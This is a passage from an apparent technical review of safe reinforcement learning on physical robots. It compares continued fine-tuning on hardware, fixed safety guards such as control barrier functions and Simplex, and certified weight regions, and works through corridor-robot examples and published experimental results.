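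The plant must also stay fixed, and freezing the weights doesn't ensure that. Akella and colleagues think their quadruped most likely failed its laboratory test because its draining battery gradually left it unable to reach its top walking speed. A sim-to-real gap measured on a full battery would not have included this effect, and a frozen policy cannot learn to compensate for it.

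## The case for continued learning on the physical robot

After engineers freeze a robot's policy, its battery drains, its motors heat up, its joints wear and floors get wet. Some roboticists therefore want the robot to keep learning from experience on its own hardware. They accept that the weights will change after any check in simulation, because updating them lets the policy adapt to the physical robot.

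### What simulators leave out

Simulators often treat a motor as a device that delivers whatever torque the policy requests. In a real motor, torque is proportional to the current i in the coils, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* gives the current's rate of change as

di/dt = (v − Ri − kω)/L,

where v is the applied voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance, ω the motor's speed and k a constant. The current takes time to build up, and a fast-spinning motor has less voltage left to drive it. A policy that trained without this lag tends to send commands that are too aggressive or badly timed. Contact with the ground adds further errors, because friction and stiffness vary as a surface wears or gets damp.

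An engineer can measure any of these effects and add it to a simulator, but the measurement describes one machine on one day. The resistance R, for example, rises as the motor warms up, and delays depend on the equipment. Javed and colleagues measured about 165 milliseconds between an image appearing on the screen and their robot moving the joystick, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. A robot moving at one metre per second travels more than 16 centimetres in 165 milliseconds.

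Even two robots built from the same plans differ. Javed's team trained a robot on each of six Atari games for six hours, then tested the stored policies on that robot and on a second one of identical design. The policies scored worse on the second robot in all six games. If the choice of robot made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 64. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the team let the policies for two of the games continue learning on the second robot, their scores improved.

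This experiment used no simulator, so the loss came from differences between two physical plants. A safety test on one robot is therefore evidence about other robots of the same model only to the extent that they behave alike.

Errors in a simulator can also change which policy looks best. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained 2,304 policies for a four-legged robot in simulation, picked ten with a wide range of simulated speeds, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on hardware. A team that uses simulation to pick the safest policy could be misled in the same way. However, the policies had trained without domain randomisation, so this was a harder test than most simulation-only policies face.

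### How fine-tuning on hardware works

In the method that As and colleagues studied, the computer trains two networks. The *actor* is the policy itself. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Both networks come from simulation, and training on the robot repeats this cycle:

1. The robot runs the policy for one episode with fixed weights, while the computer records each state, action, reward and next state. An episode lasts 250 steps on the robot arm and the car, and 1,000 on the quadruped.
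2. The computer adds these records to the replay buffer.
3. It draws records from the buffer and adjusts the critic so that Q(s, a) moves towards r + γQ(s′, a′). Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.
4. It adjusts the actor so that the policy favours actions with a high Q.
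5. A person returns the robot to a starting position, and the next episode begins with the new weights.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the work in the last step. Lupu and colleagues rewarded their robot for walking across a circle of radius 30 centimetres, and reversed the rewarded direction when it left the circle, so nobody had to carry it back. The robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, although people sometimes had to untangle it from its cables.

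The learning cycle itself does not prevent damage. For safety, As and colleagues relied on people to intervene. Lupu's team restricted the joints so that the legs couldn't hit each other, and shortened the initial period of random movement to about four minutes. Even so, parts cracked during development, and in one trial a leg broke and took ten minutes to repair.

Javed's team gave their joystick robot a reflex, a fast loop that monitors the current in each motor and, if it exceeds 1.2 amperes, stops the movement and cuts the torque for a millisecond. This protects the motors from overload whatever the policy commands, but a walking robot can fall over without overloading any motor.

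### Common settings that ruin a good policy

Fine-tuning can also damage the policy. As and colleagues attribute this to a "downward spiral" that starts with the critic, which learned its estimates from simulated physics. On the real robot the same actions have different results, so the critic overrates some of them. The actor shifts towards those actions, which take the robot into states where the critic has even less data, and its estimates get worse.

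They also derive an approximate bound on the harm done by one update. Let e be the distance between the critic's current weights and the weights that would best fit the present policy and data. If the computer updates the critic M times before it updates the actor, the critic's error displaces the actor's new weights by at most

β · C · q^M · e,

where β is the actor's learning rate (the size of its steps), C measures how sensitive the actor's update is to the critic, and q is the fraction of the critic's error that remains after each update. If q is 0.9, a single critic update leaves 90% of the error, and 20 updates leave 12%. So the remedy is to update the actor rarely and in small steps. The derivation assumes that q is below 1 and that the critic is already close enough to its best weights for a linear approximation to work.

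The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. The experiments covered a Franka Panda arm that lifts a cube using camera images, a Unitree Go1 quadruped that follows speed commands, and a remote-controlled car that has to park quickly at a given point. Updating the actor as often as the critic, with the same learning rate, failed to improve the policy on any of the three robots, but updating the actor once per 20 critic updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001, improved it on all of them.

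Another harmful default was to start fine-tuning with an empty replay buffer. Learning was more stable when As and colleagues took half of the training examples from simulation at first and reduced that share to zero over five episodes. If the simulated data are no longer available, a team can run the unchanged policy for several episodes to fill the buffer before the first update. Skipping this *warm start* clearly reduced performance on the quadruped and the car, but the arm learned well without it.

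To prepare for learning on the robot, the team also restored the optimiser's internal state from the simulated training, along with the slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the targets in step 3. They found that too little variety in simulation could go unnoticed until deployment. A quadruped policy trained in 128 randomised environments scored about as well in simulation as one trained in 8,192, but on the real robot it was less stable and earned much less reward.

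With the full recipe, the arm improved in about ten minutes from often failing to grasp the cube to almost always succeeding. After 20 episodes, the car no longer overshot its parking spot. The quadruped's improvement is weaker evidence that hardware training is necessary, because the team had limited the speed commands used in simulation to leave room for improvement. A policy trained in simulation on the full range of commands walked well on the robot without fine-tuning.

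These runs measure reward, not accidents, so they show how to make learning stable but not how safe it is. Small, infrequent updates slow the policy's drift from its starting point, but they don't limit how far it can eventually move. Bounding that distance would require the certified limits discussed in a later section.

### Changing only a small part of the policy

In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) keep the policy's weights fixed during fine-tuning on hardware and adjust only an extra input z, a small set of numbers called a *latent*. The network uses z to set how much it scales and shifts the values in each layer, so changing z can alter the robot's whole gait.

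The policy first trains in 1,000 simulated environments with different physics. An encoder network turns each environment's physical parameters into a value of z, and the policy learns to walk differently for different values. Nobody knows the real robot's parameters, so the team then searches in simulation for a single z that works reasonably well in all the environments. Training on the robot starts from that z, with a new critic.

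The robot, a humanoid 56 centimetres tall, walks on a treadmill while hanging from an industrial arm by four elastic ropes. The arm moves with the robot and sinks by two centimetres over 50,000 steps, gradually supporting the robot less. If the robot leans too far or pulls hard on the ropes, the arm lifts it and the attempt starts again. Twenty minutes of this training doubled the robot's walking speed. When the team instead fine-tuned every weight of an ordinary policy, the reward rose at first and then collapsed.

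The arm makes training safer, but it is also part of the system being controlled, and a policy can come to depend on it. In one comparison, Hu and colleagues kept the arm high throughout training. The reward rose quickly, then collapsed in a test with the arm lower. Hardware training can thus have its own gap between training and use, because the robot trains in a harness. The ropes were also attached during the successful policy's final test, though the robot hardly relied on them. The average vertical force on the arm was about 1 newton, or 3% of the robot's weight, compared with 3.7 newtons before fine-tuning.

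Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, do change the weights, but only in a restricted way. They freeze each weight matrix W₀ from simulation and add the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

This technique, *low-rank adaptation*, comes from work on fine-tuning language models. At rank 1, B has one column and A has one row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, training then adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the policy from simulation. In tests of ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, rank 1 recovered the original performance fastest.

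Adjusting only a few weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. The corridor policy u = −kx has only one weight, so a rank-1 update can set k to any value, including one that sends the robot into the wall.

For safety, Daneshmand's team added a *recovery policy*, a separate network that brings the robot back to a stable standing position. A filter monitors the robot during training and switches to the recovery policy when it predicts a problem, such as the body tilting too far. They tested the combination on trotting and jumping with a Unitree Go2 quadruped or a simulation of it, starting from a deliberately fragile policy. They counted falls, collisions and violations of joint limits as failures. The table gives the number of failures per training run, averaged over four runs.

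| Training method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 updates, with recovery policy | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The claim of "near-zero safety violations" is based on these counts. Daneshmand and colleagues don't state whether the counts come from the simulator or the robot. Their other hardware results cover only the jump, so at least the trot counts are probably simulated. The paper's text gives 27 failures where the table has 17.5, and it describes the combined method as free of failures although the table has two per run for the jump.

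The claimed 46.5% reduction in fine-tuning time is also a simulation result. It averages a 38% reduction for the trot and a 55% reduction for the jump, both measured after moving a policy from one simulator to another. On the physical Go2, an hour of fine-tuning raised the jump's average reward from −19 to −7, while fine-tuning all the weights with the recovery policy levelled off near −15. This supports the claim of faster learning on hardware, but only for the jump.

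It's unclear how much each part contributed to safety. The recovery policy roughly halved the failures in the trot and prevented about three quarters of them in the jump, and switching to rank-1 updates removed most of the rest. But the comparison didn't include rank-1 updates without the recovery policy, so they might have done nearly as well alone.

The recovery policy is also trained in simulation, so it faces the same reality gap as the policy it protects. Daneshmand's team varied masses, friction and external pushes during training to reduce this problem. A person had to define the safe region, because boundaries learned in simulation often didn't match the physical robot. The critic had a similar mismatch. Fine-tuning failed when the team froze the critic at the weights it learned in simulation, which fits the downward spiral that As and colleagues describe.

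### Choosing among policies prepared in simulation

An earlier method, *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022), tries to make every trial on the robot safe without altering any policy. It prepares a large collection of policies in simulation and lets the robot search among them. In the main experiment, a Kuka arm hits an ice-hockey puck towards a target on a table, and the puck must stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge. The collection holds one policy for each place where the puck might land. The computer chooses each policy by its safety score, which is the puck's smallest distance from the edge across several simulations with different friction.

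On the robot, two statistical models (*Gaussian processes*) predict the reward and the safety score of each policy. They start from the simulated values and adjust their predictions after every shot. Each prediction of safety has a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. Before a shot, the algorithm rejects every policy for which

μ − κσ < λ,

where λ is the safety limit and κ sets the degree of caution. It then picks the remaining policy with the best prospect of improving the reward.

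If the model's predictions and uncertainties are accurate for the real table, the chance that a permitted shot breaks the limit is at most Φ(−κ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For κ = 2 this is about 2.3%. Over 15 shots, the chance of at least one violation is then at most about 34%, by the union bound. Raising κ to 3.3 brings this bound below 1%, but the algorithm then rejects more policies, perhaps including the best one.

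In eight repetitions of 15 shots each on the physical arm, SafeAPT never broke the limit. A version that didn't use real shots to correct the simulated safety scores broke it 4.4 times per 15 shots on average. This is good evidence for learning on hardware, because even worst-case scores over a range of simulated friction were unreliable until real data corrected them. The 120 shots without a violation are weaker evidence that the method is safe. Even if they had been independent runs of a single policy, they would rule out only violation rates above 2.5% at 95% confidence. In one simulated task, where an arm had to avoid forbidden areas, SafeAPT broke the limit about five times in 300 trials.

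SafeAPT can only choose policies already in its collection. Kaushik and colleagues suggest refining the chosen policy afterwards with a cautious search over its parameters, but they note that such searches on physical robots are practical for only about ten parameters, and their hockey policy has 119. The fine-tuning methods from 2025 and 2026 instead adjust a latent input or a low-rank part of the weights, and protect the robot with a supporting arm or a recovery policy. These methods can produce new behaviour, but they lack SafeAPT's estimate of the risk before each trial.

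### What a clean training record proves

Suppose a robot completes 299 training episodes without an accident. The sampling rule doesn't give a 1% bound for the resulting policy, because the rule requires fixed weights. With the settings of As and colleagues, the actor changes 62 times between episodes, so the record contains one run from each of 299 policies. From these runs we can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the mean violation rate across those policies was at most 1%. But the team deploys the policy produced by the last update, which hasn't been run yet.

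A recovery policy can make the record look even better. On the slippery floor, where a is 1.35 and k is 0.3, the corridor robot's deviation from the middle grows by 5% at each step. Suppose a recovery policy moves the robot back to 0.5 whenever its deviation exceeds 0.8. Starting from 0.5, the robot drifts to 0.81 in ten steps and is moved back, so it never touches a wall. If the reward penalises only contact with the wall, the penalty never applies and training may leave k unchanged. The robot could train for a million steps without a violation, yet without the recovery policy it would hit the wall on the fifteenth step. A team should report how often the recovery policy is used along with the violations, so that readers can see this problem.

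A robot training on hardware also learns only from the situations it encounters. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* lists the rarity of dangerous disturbances as a drawback of learning on the robot. A delivery robot that never meets a running child during fine-tuning gets no practice at avoiding one, and may even forget some of what it learned about such emergencies in simulation.

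Defenders of hardware training can reply that a proof about the wrong plant is no better. The corridor policy with k = 0.3 passed its proof and still hit the real wall, whereas a robot that trains on the real floor can at least encounter the error and correct it. In the hockey experiment, which used a physical robot, the simulated safety scores were also wrong, and a few real shots were enough to improve them.

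This reply is effective against a proof that ignores the reality gap, but less so against the worst-case checks in the previous section, which would have rejected k = 0.3 once someone had measured the gap on the real floor. It also doesn't justify trusting a fine-tuned policy without testing it, because real data only make the policy more likely to suit the plant.

For some robots the test is practical. The parking car takes about four seconds per episode, so once training stops, 299 runs with fixed weights would take about 21 minutes of driving, plus the time to reset the car. The 2,995 runs needed for a 0.1% bound would take about three and a half hours of driving. A crash in one of those runs might damage a bumper, whereas a single failure by a robot that works among people could injure someone.

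The amount of testing also grows with the number of robots. If 500 cars each learn on their own, there are 500 policies to test, and at 299 runs each, that takes 149,500 runs. Testing only one car would avoid nearly all of that work, but the result may not hold for the others, because the cars no longer share the same weights and the Atari experiment suggests that even the same weights can perform differently on two bodies.

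## The case for a fixed safety guard around a changing policy

When every robot in a fleet keeps learning, a team has to repeat its safety tests after each update. A *safety guard*, also called a shield or safety filter, is meant to avoid this work. It is a separate component between the policy and the motors that replaces any command that fails a safety check. Engineers verify the guard once, keep it fixed, and let the policy change.

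The guard can be much simpler than the policy because what it checks doesn't depend on the task. For example, the same check of whether a car can still brake in time applies when the car is parking and when it is racing.

### One control step with a guard

At each time step, the robot's computer goes through this sequence:

1. The policy reads the sensors and proposes a command u.
2. The guard takes the current state x and uses its own model of the plant to predict the state that u would lead to.
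3. If the prediction lies inside a *safe set* of states, the guard sends u to the motors unchanged.
4. Otherwise it sends a safe command instead, often the one closest to u.

The safe set must exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car that is 10 centimetres from a wall and needs 25 centimetres to stop has not crashed, but no command can prevent the crash. From every state in the safe set, at least one available command must keep the system in the set. Brunke and colleagues require this to hold for every model error and disturbance within a stated range.

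A *control barrier function* b(x) describes the safe set with a single number, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. In discrete time, the guard accepts a command only if

b(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · b(current state),

where γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 1, the next state only has to be safe. With γ = 0.5, the robot can use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step, so it has to slow down as it nears the edge. After n steps, b is at least (1 − γ)^n times its starting value, so if it starts at zero or above it never becomes negative.

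For the corridor robot, whose deviation from the middle becomes x′ = ax + u, let b(x) = 1 − |x|, the distance to the nearer wall. Suppose a = 1.2 and the steering command u is limited to 0.3 in either direction. Fine-tuning has lowered the policy's weight k to 0.15, so without a guard the robot drifts from 0.5 into the wall on the fifteenth step. With a guard and γ = 0.5, the first 13 commands pass unchanged and take the robot to 0.943. The next command would take it to 0.990, but the guard allows at most 0.971, so it makes the robot steer slightly harder. The robot keeps approaching the wall but never touches it.

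This argument doesn't depend on k. It requires only that every safe state has an acceptable command and that the guard blocks all other commands. Holding the robot at the wall takes a steering command of 0.2, which is within the limit. The guarantee would be the same whether the policy had a weight of −5, which steers towards the wall, or was a network with a billion weights. The proof is about the guard and the plant model M, so changing the policy's weights from w to w′ can't invalidate it, but replacing M with the physical plant P can.

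Researchers have tried guards on robots with plainly unsafe policies. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a robot's only policy was to accelerate forwards at 2 metres per second squared. The guard, which ran 20 times a second, steered it around the obstacles in a hallway and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, a person tried to drive the robot into tree trunks, and the guard slowed it and turned it away.

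*CarryOn* (2026) reports a similar test with a robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When an obstacle was added, the robot never completed the task without touching it in 20 attempts on its own, but did so in all 20 attempts with a guard. Twenty clean attempts can only rule out failure rates above 14% at 95% confidence, but the difference is far too large to be chance. In the paper's simulated tests, safety training alone was much less reliable. A policy fine-tuned on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations still broke the safety rules in 52.6% of episodes.

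### Handing over to a trusted controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a guard can hand control to a simple controller that engineers already trust, instead of searching for the closest safe command at every step. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller that may do little more than halt the machine, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while the system runs, so using it to guard a policy that keeps learning is close to its original purpose.

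*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks. A decision module switches to the safe controller if the network's command would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the safe controller can't guarantee safety. The network continues to output commands, which the robot doesn't execute, and trains until it is unlikely to repeat the mistake and can regain control.

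Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, adapted Simplex to a policy that learns in simulation and then keeps learning on the robot. They call the policy the student and the verified controller the teacher. Their safe set is an ellipsoid, and a single number measures how far out the robot is, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the boundary. When this number reaches a threshold below 1, the teacher takes over for a set number of steps and moves the robot back towards the centre. The teacher's commands also replace the student's in the replay buffer, so the student learns from corrected examples. Both controllers run continuously, because the robot might become unable to recover while waiting for the teacher to start up.

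Cao and colleagues claim that the robot is safe at every stage of learning, even if the student never becomes safe. For this to hold for any student, the threshold has to allow for the worst command, because the switching rule depends only on the robot's state. Suppose the teacher takes over when the corridor robot's deviation reaches 0.8. A student at 0.7 that steers the wrong way at full strength moves the robot to 1.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.14, through the wall, before the teacher can act. The threshold would have to be 0.58 or lower to prevent this. A rule that also checks the proposed command, as in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, can let the student go closer to the wall.

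The teacher also has to work on the real plant, whose equations include an unknown mismatch between model and reality. A later version of this design, in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), updates the teacher's model from the latest sensor data when the teacher takes over. *Real-DRL* (2025), which includes tests on a real quadruped, also adjusts how the student samples its training data, because the data contains few dangerous cases. A teacher that updates its model may suit the real floor better, but it is no longer fixed, so its proof has to cover every model that the sensor data might produce.

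### Checking the plant against the model

A robot can also check during operation whether its model still fits. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into *runtime monitors*. These check whether the safety proof allows each command and whether the robot's surroundings respond as the model assumes. The monitors are simple formulas in measured quantities, so a robot can evaluate them quickly, and a further proof connects them to the original safety proof. If a check fails, a fallback controller takes over, as in Simplex.

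In the corridor, suppose the guard's model has a = 1.2 and allows prediction errors of up to 0.05, but the real floor is slippery and a is 1.35. The policy with k = 0.15 starts at 0.5. The guard predicts 0.525 and passes the command, but the robot moves to 0.6. The prediction error of 0.075 exceeds the limit and triggers the monitor, so on the next step the fallback steers at full strength and brings the robot back to 0.51. Without the monitor, the guard would keep predicting safe positions and pass every command, and the robot would hit the wall on the fourth step.

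A monitor helps only if the error shows up while the robot can still recover. If the floor is dry up to 0.9 from the middle and slippery from there on, a robot at 0.9 gets no warning. The guard predicts that the robot will move to 0.945, but it moves to 1.08, through the wall, before there is any error to measure.

Mitsch suggests using monitors to compare the robot's safety margins with those in simulation. If the margins are smaller on the robot, real conditions may differ from those in training, even though the robot hasn't broken any rule yet. The paper presents this as a challenge for future research.

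### Verifying a small part of a large policy

A guard that intervenes constantly can spoil the robot's performance, so it helps to know in advance where the policy is already safe. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a framework, FEARL, that makes this possible by dividing the policy into a large controller and a small safety module. The controller condenses camera images and a written instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The safety module, a network with two layers of 32 units, computes the robot's action from this list and readings from simple sensors.

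In the indoor task, a laser scanner (LiDAR) gives the robot 11 distance readings across the half-circle in front of it. The robot can turn left, turn right or go forward. Five rules forbid some of these actions when distances are below 20 centimetres, and all five are network properties. For example, the robot must not go forward when the three middle distances are that short.

A verification program checks the rules for every list of numbers the controller could send, so the certificate still holds if the controller changes or completely misinterprets the scene. Changing the safety module requires a new check, which took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes in the simulated tasks.

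The program divides the module's input space into boxes and certifies those that pass its check. For the physical robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, it certified 77.1% of the space by volume. It couldn't certify the other 22.9%, though that part may still be safe. When the module's input falls in the uncertified part, a guard checks each action against the rules and replaces any action that breaks one.

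| Task | Input space certified | Success without and with the guard | Violations or collisions without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated 2D arena | 99.4% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Simulated indoor navigation, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
| Simulated indoor navigation, vision-language-action controller | 91.2% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
| Simulated outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |
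| Physical Stretch 2, indoors | 77.1% | 61.1%, 61.1% | 27.8%, 0% |

Corsi and colleagues report 18 episodes on the physical robot, run without retraining the policy. The success rate was the same with and without the guard, but 27.8% of the unguarded episodes ended in collisions, compared with none of the guarded ones. Assuming this means 5 of 18 episodes against 0 of 18, all five collisions would fall in the unguarded group only about one time in 44 if the guard had no effect. The guard therefore very probably helped, but 18 episodes without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence.

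One failure during the tests shows the advantage of giving the guard its own sensor. The tracking system gave the controller a wrong position, which disrupted its navigation, but the robot still avoided obstacles because the guard relied only on the LiDAR.

The certificate is weaker than a proof about every input because the verification program only samples points. For the physical robot, the program's settings allowed up to 0.5% of the certified volume to break the rules, at 97.6% confidence. If the robot encountered all inputs equally often, it would break a rule in at most 0.4% of steps. But a robot may spend most of its time in a small part of the input space. If its time were spread evenly over just 1% of the space, the bound that Corsi and colleagues derive would allow violations in up to 39% of steps.

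The controller influences which part that is, so this bound depends on the controller's weights. A team could remove this dependence by running the guard on certified inputs too, which would add almost no time because the guard only compares 11 distances with a threshold.

### Rehearsing each run in a digital twin

The digital-twin system in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* checks a whole episode in a virtual rehearsal of one or two seconds before the physical arm moves. The check applies to the commands themselves, so it doesn't depend on the policy's weights either. When the researchers replaced a small obstacle with a larger one, the old policy collided with it in the twin, so the system retrained the policy there before using it on the physical arm. Retraining took about two hours per run, with four runs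 sharing a graphics card.

If the twin is wrong, a collision-free rehearsal shows only that the virtual arm missed the virtual obstacle. The twin's object positions are correct only if the camera never moves and every object rests directly on the table, so bumping the camera or stacking two boxes puts objects in the wrong place in the twin. If the virtual arm clears a box by 2 centimetres but the real box is 3 centimetres closer to the arm's path, the physical arm will hit it. The rehearsal also can't detect a hand that reaches into the workspace afterwards.

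The policy also trains in the twin that checks it, so behaviour that works only because of an error in the twin will pass the preview too. The preview is therefore better at catching a bad update than a reality gap.

Sending commands planned in advance can make a reality gap more dangerous. Suppose the corridor robot's policy has k = 0.3 and plans its commands in a twin where a is 1.2. If the robot carries out these commands on the slippery floor, starting from 0.5, it hits the wall on the sixth step. If the same policy responded to the robot's actual position, the robot wouldn't hit the wall until the fifteenth step. The risk is smaller for a robot arm, because its joint controllers correct small position errors as it moves.

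The reported success rates all come from the twin, and the physical arm appears only in a video, so the study gives no failure rate for hardware. The researchers acknowledge that a plan may become unsafe before the arm carries it out. They suggest adding methods such as control barrier functions, which could check commands while the arm is moving.

### What the guard still depends on

Even if a guard's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy's weights, it can still fail on hardware because it depends on the guard's own plant model, sensors, reaction time and backup controller.

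Engineers usually compensate for an inaccurate model by adding a safety margin. If they have measured the one-step error in the corridor as at most 0.15|x|, the guard can allow for that worst case, which is the actual error on the slippery floor. With steering limited to 0.3, the robot can hold its position only up to a deviation of 0.857, because beyond that it drifts outwards faster than it can steer back. The safe set therefore has to shrink from 1 to 0.857. With this set and γ = 1, the guard corrects the third command from the policy with k = 0.15, and the robot stays off the wall.

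In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot with a guard completed all ten runs through randomly arranged obstacles, compared with seven for the best planner without one. The barrier function sometimes became slightly negative, perhaps because of model error or sensor noise, which meant that the robot had left the predicted safe set and the guarantee no longer applied. The robot still didn't collide, probably partly because the guard treated obstacles as larger than they were. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the barrier condition itself robust to model error. In simulation with a mismatched model, the humanoid's feet overlapped by more than 3 centimetres without the guard and stayed apart with it.

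Safety margins don't help if the sensors miss the obstacle. In the FEARL experiment, when the laser gets no valid reading in a direction, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres. The guard would therefore treat a glass door that returns no reflection as open space. The 11 rays are also 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 centimetres at a distance of 20 centimetres, wide enough for a chair leg. Corsi and colleagues say their guarantee holds as long as the sensors are properly calibrated, but calibration would solve neither problem. Treating a missing reading as an obstacle would be safer but would cause some unnecessary stops.

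The same software averages the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. Suppose the way ahead is clear for 3 metres and somebody puts a foot 15 centimetres in front of the robot. With five scans, the average falls below the 20-centimetre threshold only when all five include the foot, about 0.4 seconds after the first one does. In that time, the simulated robot would travel 10 centimetres at its top speed of 0.25 metres per second. Engineers can add this distance to the threshold, but they have to measure the delay on the real machine.

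The delay can also depend on the policy if both run on the same computer, because a larger network may leave the guard less computing time. *Physical AI* (2026) describes separate real-time controllers and reserved memory bandwidth as ways to isolate safety functions. It also recommends monitoring the guard's assumptions, including how recent the sensor data are, how inaccurate the model's predictions are, and whether a safe command is available.

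Sometimes no safe command is available. In FEARL's indoor task, if all the distances on the far left and far right are below 20 centimetres, the rules together forbid turning left, turning right and going forward. The robot then needs a fallback, such as stopping. Stopping is safe for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall too.

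Some guards also depend on the policy by design. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the guard is a second network that learns to correct one frozen policy, so its training provides little evidence of how well it would correct a different one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) raises a similar concern about failure detectors that use the policy's internal features, since an update can change both those features and the states the robot visits.

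The policy can also come to depend on the guard. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains each policy with the guard it will run with, so that it learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) adapts an existing policy to a guard already on the robot. Such training should reduce the conflict that Brunke and colleagues warn of, in which the policy keeps proposing commands that the guard has to correct. But a policy that relies on the guard's corrections may be dangerous without them. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore recommends logging both the proposed and the executed commands.

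Even a guard that works perfectly covers only the properties engineers wrote into it. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a guard made a robot arm stack blocks in the right order but had no rule against collisions, and the arm tended to hit the blocks it had already stacked. FEARL's rules, which use only distances or positions, can't stop a robot from putting a glass too close to the edge of a table. Anyone who fine-tunes a policy for a new task has to check whether the task brings hazards the guard's rules don't cover.

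Defenders of fixed guards can reply that most of these problems are easier to test for than problems in a changing policy. The guarantee has to hold for every command, so engineers can test the guard on hardware with deliberately bad commands, as the researchers did in the forest. Random commands would be too mild, as random disturbances are in simulation. A better test sends the robot towards the hazard at every step, at the highest speed the guard allows, and repeats this on the slipperiest floor and with the weakest battery the robot will have in use.

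## The case for certifying or re-checking every update

A safety guard leaves the policy itself unverified. Some researchers would rather verify the policy and keep it verified while it learns. On this view, fine-tuning is acceptable as long as the robot runs only weights that have been proved safe. A team can either prove in advance that a whole region of weights is safe and keep every update inside it, or verify the new weights after each update, reusing as much of the old proof as possible.

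One check per episode is enough to cover every update in the method of As and colleagues, because it changes the weights only between episodes. Repeating the check also doesn't make a formal proof less reliable, whereas repeated statistical tests give a bad policy more chances to pass by luck.

### A certified region of weights

Such a region is already known for the corridor robot, whose deviation becomes (a − k)x at each step. If a lies between 1.1 and 1.4, every k from 0.4 to 2.1 is safe, so the property still holds wherever fine-tuning moves k within this interval. If the learning algorithm proposes k = 0.15 because the reward penalises steering, the computer instead uses the nearest certified value, 0.4.

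Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this idea to neural networks. Let φ(θ, x, y) score the error that a network with weights θ makes on an input x whose correct output is y. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected region of weights that contains the current weights and in which every θ satisfies

E[φ(θ, x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over all the inputs the network may meet and δ is the largest acceptable average error. The definition doesn't mention the new training data or the learning algorithm, so the guarantee holds even if someone chose the data maliciously. It also promises nothing about how well the network will learn the new task. A region containing only the current weights satisfies the definition but allows no learning, so the aim is to find a large one.

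Finding the largest region is intractable when it can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes. They mention boxes and zonotopes, which can have slanted sides, but develop the method for boxes. A box gives each weight its own lower and upper limit.

Boxes exclude many safe weights. Suppose the corridor policy is a two-layer network, u = −k₁k₂x, with both weights at 1. A box that lets each weight range from 0.64 to 1.44 is safe, because the product stays between 0.41 and 2.07. The weights 2 and 0.5 give the same policy as the original weights but lie outside the box, so the method would move them to 1.44 and 0.64, which changes the policy for no benefit.

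To find a good box, the computer runs what mathematicians call a primal-dual search:

1. It starts with a box around the trained weights and a sample of data.
2. It bounds the worst average error in the box by *interval bound propagation*. This means replacing each weight by its interval and computing, layer by layer, limits that the outputs can't exceed. It takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.
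3. It adjusts the sides of the box to increase (size of the box) + λ(δ − worst error), where λ sets the penalty for breaking the requirement.
4. It raises λ while the worst error is above δ and lowers it otherwise, then returns to step 2. It saves a copy of the box at regular intervals.
5. At the end, it computes a certificate for each saved box. The search needs a smooth approximation of accuracy, but the certificate uses accuracy itself.

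During fine-tuning, a step called *projection* moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest endpoint. Projection works with any learning algorithm and sets a hard limit on drift, which small, infrequent updates do not. If the network learns several tasks in turn, its weights have to stay in the intersection of the boxes for all the earlier tasks.

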